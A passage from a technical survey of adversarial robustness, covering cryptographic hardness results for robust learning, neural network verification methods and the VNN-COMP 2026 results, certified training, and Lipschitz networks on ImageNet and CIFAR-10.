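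Knowing the primes makes it easy to classify unaltered strings. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that for altered strings, the efficient classifier has to undo the changes by trying every possible set of flipped bits. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of three bits, but more than 10²³ sets of ten.

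Degwekar and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after many bits have changed. They combine it with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. The recipe for an example has four steps:

1. Draw a random string x and use the key to compute the function's output, a single bit.
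2. Append that bit to x for class 0, or the opposite bit for class 1.
3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code.
4. Put the class label in front as one plain bit.

An ordinary learner can classify the examples by reading the first bit, but the adversary can overwrite that bit. Someone with the key can still decode the rest, recompute the pseudorandom function's output and compare it with the decoded value, even if the adversary has flipped an eighth of the bits. Without the key, classifying these examples amounts to predicting the pseudorandom function. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so a few hundred examples would determine a 128-bit key, but a learner would have to search through up to 2¹²⁸ keys to find it.

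This construction requires only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

Another construction uses learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of telling slightly corrupted codewords of a random linear code from random strings. Class 0 contains codewords, and class 1 contains codewords with every bit flipped. From uncorrupted examples, a learner can work out the code by solving linear equations and can generate new examples. Once an adversary flips some bits at random, both classes look like random strings. With a trapdoor, which is secret information about the code, an efficient classifier can tolerate up to about 0.1√m flipped bits out of m, or 10 out of 10,000. A classifier with unlimited computing time could tolerate about 1,000. Under a stronger assumption, no efficient classifier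 is robust at that higher noise level. The same construction works with learning with errors (LWE), a similar problem that uses numbers modulo a large prime instead of bits.

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one. Examples from the two classes are still very different after the attack, because the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient learner can tell them apart. If a program can generate samples from a pair of distributions with both properties, the pair yields a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if pictures turned out to be a source of cryptography, so they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that efficient algorithms exist for natural tasks and nobody has found them yet.

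This argument is weakened by the converse's demanding definition of hardness, which requires a single efficient adversary to reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. A natural task could be hard in a milder way. For instance, efficient learners might reach 75% robust accuracy but not 95%, and the theorem would not then imply that cryptographic primitives exist.

### When the obstacle is data

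*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on robust learning that holds however much computing time is available. The result concerns monotone conjunctions, rules that give label 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. If inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, these rules are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples against an adversary that can flip a number of bits proportional to log n. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

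Suppose two rules use separate sets of 40 bits, and each labels an input 1 only if all 40 of its bits are 1. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, so a million random examples will almost certainly all have label 0 under both rules. But an adversary that can flip 20 bits can turn about 81% of inputs into ones that satisfy exactly one rule. Any classifier mislabels each of these altered inputs under one rule or the other, so its robust error is 40% or more for at least one of them. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the examples don't distinguish the two rules. A learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels avoids the problem, because it can start from a string of ones and switch off one bit at a time to find which bits the rule uses.

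This is consistent with the theorem that few examples suffice, because the two results define robustness differently. Gourdeau and colleagues require the classifier to match the true rule at the altered input, where the correct label may have changed, while Bubeck and colleagues require it to keep the original label, as adversarial training does. Under the second definition, a classifier that always answers 0 would be almost perfectly robust in this example.

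### Limiting the adversary's computation

Computational hardness can also help the defender. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, take any task with a vulnerable classifier and add to each input a digital signature and the public key for checking it. Creating a valid signature requires a private key. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer.

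Changing only the signature doesn't help the attacker, since the rest of the input stays the same. Changing the rest requires forging a new signature, which is infeasible in polynomial time. Substituting a different public key would take more changes than the rules allow, because an error-correcting code protects the key. An attacker with unlimited time can find a forgery by exhaustive search. If the original classifier errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacked ones, the new classifier's error is about 2% against every polynomial-time attacker and about 90% against an unlimited one.

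Unlike a certificate, this guarantee doesn't cover attackers with unlimited time, but it is much stronger than resistance to the attacks someone has tried. An attacker can still make the classifier reject an input by changing a single bit. For systems that must always answer, such as traffic-sign readers, Garg and colleagues construct a separate task where the error is near zero against efficient attackers and near 1/2 against unlimited ones. They also prove that any gap of this kind requires problems in NP that are hard on average. Their tasks are artificial too, because ordinary photographs don't come with signatures. A camera could sign its files, but this would not protect against a sticker on the road sign.

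### Do these results explain fragile image classifiers?

The constructions show that an efficient algorithm cannot always find a robust classifier, even when one exists and a modest amount of data determines it. They would explain why image classifiers are fragile only if images resembled the constructed tasks, and there is little evidence that they do. In those tasks, the designer adds one easy clue, which the adversary can erase, and deliberately hides the rest so that using them requires a secret key, whereas people can recognize a cat without one.

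Progress since 2018 also suggests that natural image classification does not closely resemble the constructed problems. Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defense at the time was less than 50% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, and the record is now about 75%. On the constructed problems with two classes, no efficient learner would do noticeably better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, a milder kind of hardness is still possible, since matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

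### The assumptions in December 2026

The hardness results for verifying trained networks, abstaining on unfamiliar inputs and finding invariant predictors also depend on assumptions. Any NP-hardness result among them rules out an efficient algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have considered proving VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

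In late October, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it gives no speedup on inputs that fit in a computer.

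None of the constructions in this section assumes ETH. Their own assumptions stand as follows:

| Construction | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, hidden directions | None, but covers only SQ algorithms | Unaffected |
| Bubeck and colleagues, secret primes | Quadratic residuosity | Unclear |
| Degwekar and colleagues, pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | Unaffected |
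| Degwekar and colleagues, noisy codewords | LPN or unstructured LWE | Not broken |
| Garg and colleagues, signatures | One-way functions that take exponential time to invert | Slightly narrowed |

The LWE entry needs some care because Anthropic published a quantum algorithm in November for related problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm works on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Degwekar and colleagues use a version of LWE without that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that even for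 structured lattices, the speedup appears only at sizes far beyond those in use.

In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave a somewhat faster classical algorithm for unstructured LWE. For certain parameters, it runs in time 2 to a power proportional to n/ln ln n. This is still far more than polynomial, so the hardness result still holds. None of these attacks targets LPN.

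The refutation of ETH slightly affects the signature construction. A one-way function computed by a circuit of size linear in the input length can no longer take fully exponential time to invert. Functions that need larger circuits may still take that long, and slightly less than exponential hardness would be enough if the signatures were somewhat longer.

A disclosure on December 5 made the status of quadratic residuosity unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, so the public can't tell whether factoring is affected. A large enough quantum computer would factor N in any case. If factoring is also easy on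 ordinary computers, the construction with secret primes fails, but the one with a pseudorandom function still works as long as some other one-way function exists.

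## Verifying trained neural networks

Even if nobody can find robust networks efficiently in general, a particular trained network may still be robust, and proving that it is robust is a separate problem. Take a trained classifier, an image x that it labels correctly as y, and a limit ε on how much any pixel may change. Let fᵢ be the network's score for class i. The network is robust at x if

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{i\neq y}\ \big[f_y(x')-f_i(x')\big]\ >\ 0$$

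The difference in brackets is the margin over class i. A PGD attack looks for an altered image x′ with a negative margin. A verifier instead computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for every allowed x′, and certifies the network if that bound is positive.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Most networks that people verify use ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a number a and outputs (a)₊, so it is on when a is positive and off otherwise. If we knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function of its input, and finding the lowest margin would be a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Many units stay on or off for every allowed perturbation. The others are undecided, and u undecided units allow up to 2ᵘ combinations, each with its own linear program. With 20 undecided units there are up to about a million linear programs, and with 300 the maximum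 is a 91-digit number.

No algorithm avoids this growth on every network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. One way to see why is to write a logic problem as a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each of v variables true or false so that every clause holds, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let the network's inputs be numbers from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and give it these units:

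- For each clause, one unit outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For the clause above, the unit is (x₂ − x₁ − x₃)₊.
- For each variable x, two units together compute (x)₊ − (2x − 1)₊, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative on the allowed inputs, and it is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Suppose every input starts at 1/2, where the margin is v/2, and can change by up to 1/2. The network is robust at this point exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast verifier would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Finding the worst perturbation, which is the inner maximization in adversarial training, is at least as hard, because once it is found, it is easy to check whether the margin can reach zero.

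Typical instances can be much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, and the fastest usually needed less than a second.

### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

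A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Let the original input be (0, 0) and let ε be 1, so x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. The hidden units and the margin are

$$h_1=(x_1+x_2)_+,\qquad h_2=(x_1-x_2)_+,\qquad \text{margin}=2.5-h_1-h_2$$

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct, but it does not certify the network because it is negative.

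The bound is loose because IBP does not account for the input that the two hidden units share. It allows both units to reach 2 at once, but h₁ is 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ is 2 only if x₂ = −1. This error usually grows with depth. In the example, one layer turns input ranges of width 2 into a range of width 4, and if every layer doubled the width, seven layers would multiply it by 128. The advantage of IBP is that it takes little computation, about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

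A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. If a ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU output h satisfies

$$h\ \ge\ 0,\qquad h\ \ge\ a,\qquad h\ \le\ \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

These three lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU function, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. It is a convex relaxation, which means that it replaces the true set of possible values with a larger convex set that is easier to optimize over. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each output is at most a/2 + 1. Adding the two limits gives

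$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3$$

Here x₂ cancels, which IBP could not take into account. The lower bound on the margin rises from −1.5 to −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the triangle relaxation halves the error but still fails to certify the network, even though the network is robust.

### Branch and bound

Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation are both incomplete methods, because a negative bound leaves the question open. Branch and bound resolves such cases by choosing an undecided unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bounding each one. In the example:

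1. If h₁ is off, it is 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, and this case is finished.
2. If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + x₂. With the triangle limit for h₂, the sum of the two outputs can still reach 3, so the bound remains −0.5 and h₂ needs splitting too.
3. If both units are on, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
4. If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2, and the margin is again at least 0.5.

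Every case now has a positive bound, so the network is certified. The search needed three cases instead of all four combinations of the two units' states. The reduction can be much larger in bigger networks. With 20 undecided units, finishing one case after the first split removes half of the roughly one million combinations.

Branch and bound is a complete method, because with enough time it either finishes every case or finds a real counterexample. In practice, every run has a time limit. Modern tools usually try an attack first, then bounds that are fast to compute, and then branching.

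The strongest tool, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, which is much faster than solving a linear program for each case. A ReLU unit with input a and output h satisfies h ≥ αa for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. The β refers to a method for including the on and off conditions from branching in the same calculation.

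### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026, on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses an attack and linear bounds but no branching, solved 1,551, only 544 of them by proof. Part of that gap is due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

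The overall share of solved problems says little about large networks, since nearly a third of the problems came from one set of networks with about 4,000 parameters. The table gives the number solved for five other sets, counting both proofs and counterexamples:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
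| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the vision transformer problems, although these transformers are the smallest image classifiers in the table. They have two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the problems allow changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies and normalizes quantities that all depend on the input, and the triangle relaxation covers only ReLU units. The problem set is also harder than average because its designers removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded and those that a simple linear method could already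 certify. The time limit was 100 seconds, and α,β-CROWN's proofs took from just over one second to more than a minute.

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. The allowed perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image, and Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are. Changing one pixel can leave most units decided in a network of any size. The result shows that verifiers can run on a network this large, but not that VGG-16 is robust to the perturbations people usually test on ImageNet.

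A sixth tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in about one second each. These proofs may be wrong. The competition penalizes a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed images whose counterexamples were easy to find. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problem sets and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

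A verifier's certificate is reliable only if the verifier's code is correct. To test the code, one problem set contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on it and α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

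Verifiers can also handle changes that look more like real distribution shift. In one set of 72 problems, a generative model slants handwritten digits before they reach the classifier, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. Six tools solved all 72. The proofs cover only the slanted images that the generative model can produce. Another set of 100 problems covers camera movement in indoor scenes. Three tools solved 99 of them, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

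### Training with loose bounds

Adversarial training makes networks hard to attack but does not make them easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. AutoAttack failed on 72.41% of the test images. Yet α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, although the network may well be robust on most of them.

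Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With interval bound propagation (IBP), each training step computes lower bounds on the margins and applies the usual loss to them. The loss falls as these bounds rise, so training makes the network easier to verify.

Networks trained with linear relaxations consistently do worse than those trained with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and so harder to minimize. For example, some linear methods use either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ a as the lower limit for a unit, whichever fits better, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the method from one limit to the other and make the bound jump. The other is that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are nearly exact,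 while training with other bounds does not.

The network with two hidden units illustrates the second explanation. If x₂ is replaced with w·x₂ in both units, where w is a weight between 0 and 1, the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2 for every w. The triangle bound is 2 + w, and the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Reducing w lowers the interval bound twice as fast as the triangle bound, without making the network more robust. Interval training therefore pushes w strongly towards zero, where all three values agree and verification is easy.

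But at w = 0 the network no longer uses x₂, which lowers accuracy if x₂ carries useful information. Pure interval training restricts the whole network in this way, and the resulting loss of accuracy on unaltered images is the main reason that newer methods add an attack.

### Mixing an attack with an interval bound

MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, takes a weighted average of an attack's lower bound on the worst-case loss and the upper bound from IBP:

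$$L \;=\; (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

This α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. If the worst-case loss is 1, the attack finds a loss of 0.8 and IBP gives a bound of 20.8, then α = 0.01 makes the average exactly 1. In general, the average can be above or below the worst-case loss, so it is not a bound. This does not affect the validity of the final certificate, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

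SABR, another leading method, uses an attack to find a damaging point and then applies interval bounds to a small box around that point instead of the whole set of perturbations. The smaller box makes the intervals much narrower, but the loss may not account for a worse point outside it.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in the average with a loss that trains the network to match a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student sees an attacked image and learns to give the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered image. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, so training favors ever larger margins. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, the ideal margin between them is log 8, or about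 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they do not isolate the effect of smoothness.

Melis and colleagues tested AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered images rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval loss was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

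The table lists clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and then certified accuracy, both in percent. Most of the figures come from Melis and colleagues. CC-DIST, an earlier method, also learns from a teacher but copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. The last row shows networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the verification competition.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
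|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67 / about 0 | 73.55 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

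AD-CERT's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) is 9.5 points below its teacher's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points below at 8/255, and 6.7 points below on TinyImageNet. Training for robustness had already lowered the teachers' accuracy, so the full loss is larger. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are also much bigger networks, reach a clean accuracy of about 99.5%.

Mixing in an attack clearly helps at smaller perturbation sizes. But at 8/255, all the certified accuracies lie between 35.28% and 35.84%, and plain IBP is about half a point behind the best. Even the best is less than half the record empirical robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same size. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. SortNet, an architecture with built-in limits on its sensitivity, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 without interval training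 of a ReLU network.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. AD-CERT's gain in certified accuracy over the best earlier ReLU method averages 0.37 points across the three benchmarks, while the standard sampling error for an accuracy of 65% on 10,000 images is about 0.5 points. Tuning matters more than sampling error. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-DIST themselves with AD-CERT's teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the published 64.60%.

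Kaulen and colleagues systematically studied the effect of tuning. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one setting of each can be misleading. They gave IBP, MTL-IBP, SABR and an older method called CROWN-IBP the same search budget of 300 training runs per benchmark, then compared each method's best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The older methods were much better than published results suggested. CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved by about 2 points on both measures. At the smaller perturbation sizes, SABR was generally best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

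Verification also takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the best settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which settings came out best. Most of the time had gone into images that the verifier never solved.

Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness, because the network may be robust on some of those unsolved images. For the competition, Kaulen also trained a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower network. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the test images, so the wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the narrower network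 is 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy also limits error under distribution shift. On every distribution within an ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original one, the error rate cannot exceed the share of images without a certificate. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the limit is 34.92%, plus about 1.2 points for sampling error at 95% confidence with 10,000 images.

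This calculation is valid only if nobody used the test images to choose the network. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, and the main comparison in their own paper does the same to match earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every method did worse on the test set. Published certified accuracies therefore tend to overstate how many new images could be certified for the same network, although the proofs for individual test images are still correct.

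## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

A verifier's search can take minutes for one small image. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing avoid this search by building classifiers whose outputs provably change slowly as the input changes. Lipschitz networks constrain the weights, while randomized smoothing takes a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input. Both methods have produced certificates on ImageNet.

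Most of these certificates limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, so changing all of them by one brightness step, or 1/255, gives a length of 1.52. A length of 36/255, or about 0.14, allows a change of 36 steps to one value but is too small for a change of a tenth of a step to every value.

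### The margin as a certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of scores that a network gives to the classes. F is Lipschitz with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Let m be the margin, the lead of the top class over the runner-up. If the input moves by δ, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. The shortest way for the runner-up to catch up is for the top score to fall by m/2 while the other rises by m/2, which moves the score vector by m/√2. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

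$$\|\delta\|\ <\ \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64. The formula extends to other norms with a different factor in place of √2, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize that once L is known, a certificate takes a single pass through the network. They also point out that the certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct; a wrong answer with a large margin also gets a large radius.

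Computing the Lipschitz constant L of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, but an upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1.

This product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs still have a true constant of 1, but the product is about a million, so the certified radius for a margin of 0.9 would be below one millionth.

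Rescaling each layer so that its largest singular value is 1 makes the Lipschitz bound 1, but the certificate remains weak because each layer shrinks differences in directions with smaller singular values. If a difference between two images is multiplied by 0.8 in each of 32 layers, less than a thousandth of it reaches the output, and the margins become tiny. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this shrinkage because they preserve the length of every vector. They also make the product of the layers' largest singular values a tight bound, so nearly all successful Lipschitz networks use weights that are orthogonal or close to it.

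### Scaling up with rotations and shifts

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Earlier methods let the optimizer adjust an unconstrained matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one during training, using matrix inverses or other expensive operations. In LipNeXt, published in January 2026, the optimizer instead moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply the current weights X by a small rotation:

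$$X\ \leftarrow\ X\,e^{A},\qquad e^{A}\ =\ I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

A is computed from the gradient so that its transpose is −A, which makes e^A orthogonal. Computing e^A exactly is slow, but training steps for large networks are small, so the first few terms of its power series are enough. For a two-dimensional rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after the A² term stretches lengths by one part in ten million. A million such steps would add up to a stretch of about 10%, so once per pass through the data the algorithm replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

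Convolutions, which combine neighboring pixels, can also destroy fine detail and the margin that depends on it. For example, a filter that averages two neighbors turns a pattern alternating between 1 and −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also replaces ReLU with an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

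The table gives clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++, extra synthetic images | 83 million | 49.0 / 38.3 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, extra synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
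| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

LipNeXt's speed for its size is impressive, but its gain in certified accuracy is more modest. The one-billion-parameter network takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while BRONet, a twelfth of its size, takes 10.5. At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt beats the BRONet trained with extra images by only half a point. This LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters, but was trained without the extra images. Doubling LipNeXt's size added 0.9 points at that radius and 1.3 at radius 1.

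Ordinary classifiers are still much more accurate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEiT-large, a standard pretrained model, classifies 88.6% of ImageNet validation images correctly. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 31.6 points lower with the smaller radius and 47.6 points lower with the larger one.

On CIFAR-10 the method compares better with the alternatives. A 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with synthetic images reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 55.8% of test images at a radius of 108/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so that radius covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most 1.94/255. Certified training reached about 65% certified accuracy at 2/255 per value with smaller networks and no synthetic images, but LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per certificate.

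### From a Lipschitz constant to a bound under shift

A Lipschitz bound also limits how much a shift in the whole distribution can hurt. Let g(x) be the expected loss of the model on inputs at x, and suppose g has Lipschitz constant L. Let ρ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs, with the distance moved as the transport cost. Moving an input by a distance s changes its expected loss by at most Ls, and averaging over the cheapest transport plan gives

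$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[g] + \rho L$$

We can compute this bound for the largest LipNeXt at radius 36/255, or about 0.141. We use a loss that is 1 on a misclassified image and falls linearly to 0 as the certified radius of a correct answer grows to 0.141. This loss is never below the classification error. In a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius changes by no more than the distance the image moves, so the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.141, or about 7.1. The network certifies 41.2% of images at this radius. Those images have a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of at most 1, so the average loss is at most 0.588.

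If the images move by ρ = 0.01 on average and keep their labels, the error rate on the test distribution is at most 0.588 + 0.071, or about 66%, ignoring sampling error. At ρ = 0.058 the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous. Brightening every image by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, can be a shift of 1.52, about 26 times that limit. Dividing all the scores by ten would not improve the bound, because the margins would shrink by the same factor as L.

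Gokavarapu and colleagues omit the condition about labels. They state the bound for covariate shift with an L computed only from the network and the loss function, and this version is false. For a classifier that answers "cat" for every input, this L is zero, so the bound allows no increase in error. But if all the training inputs lie just on the cat side of a fixed boundary and all the test inputs just on the dog side, the error rises from 0 to 100%. The published proof wrongly uses the same distribution of labels for two nearby inputs.

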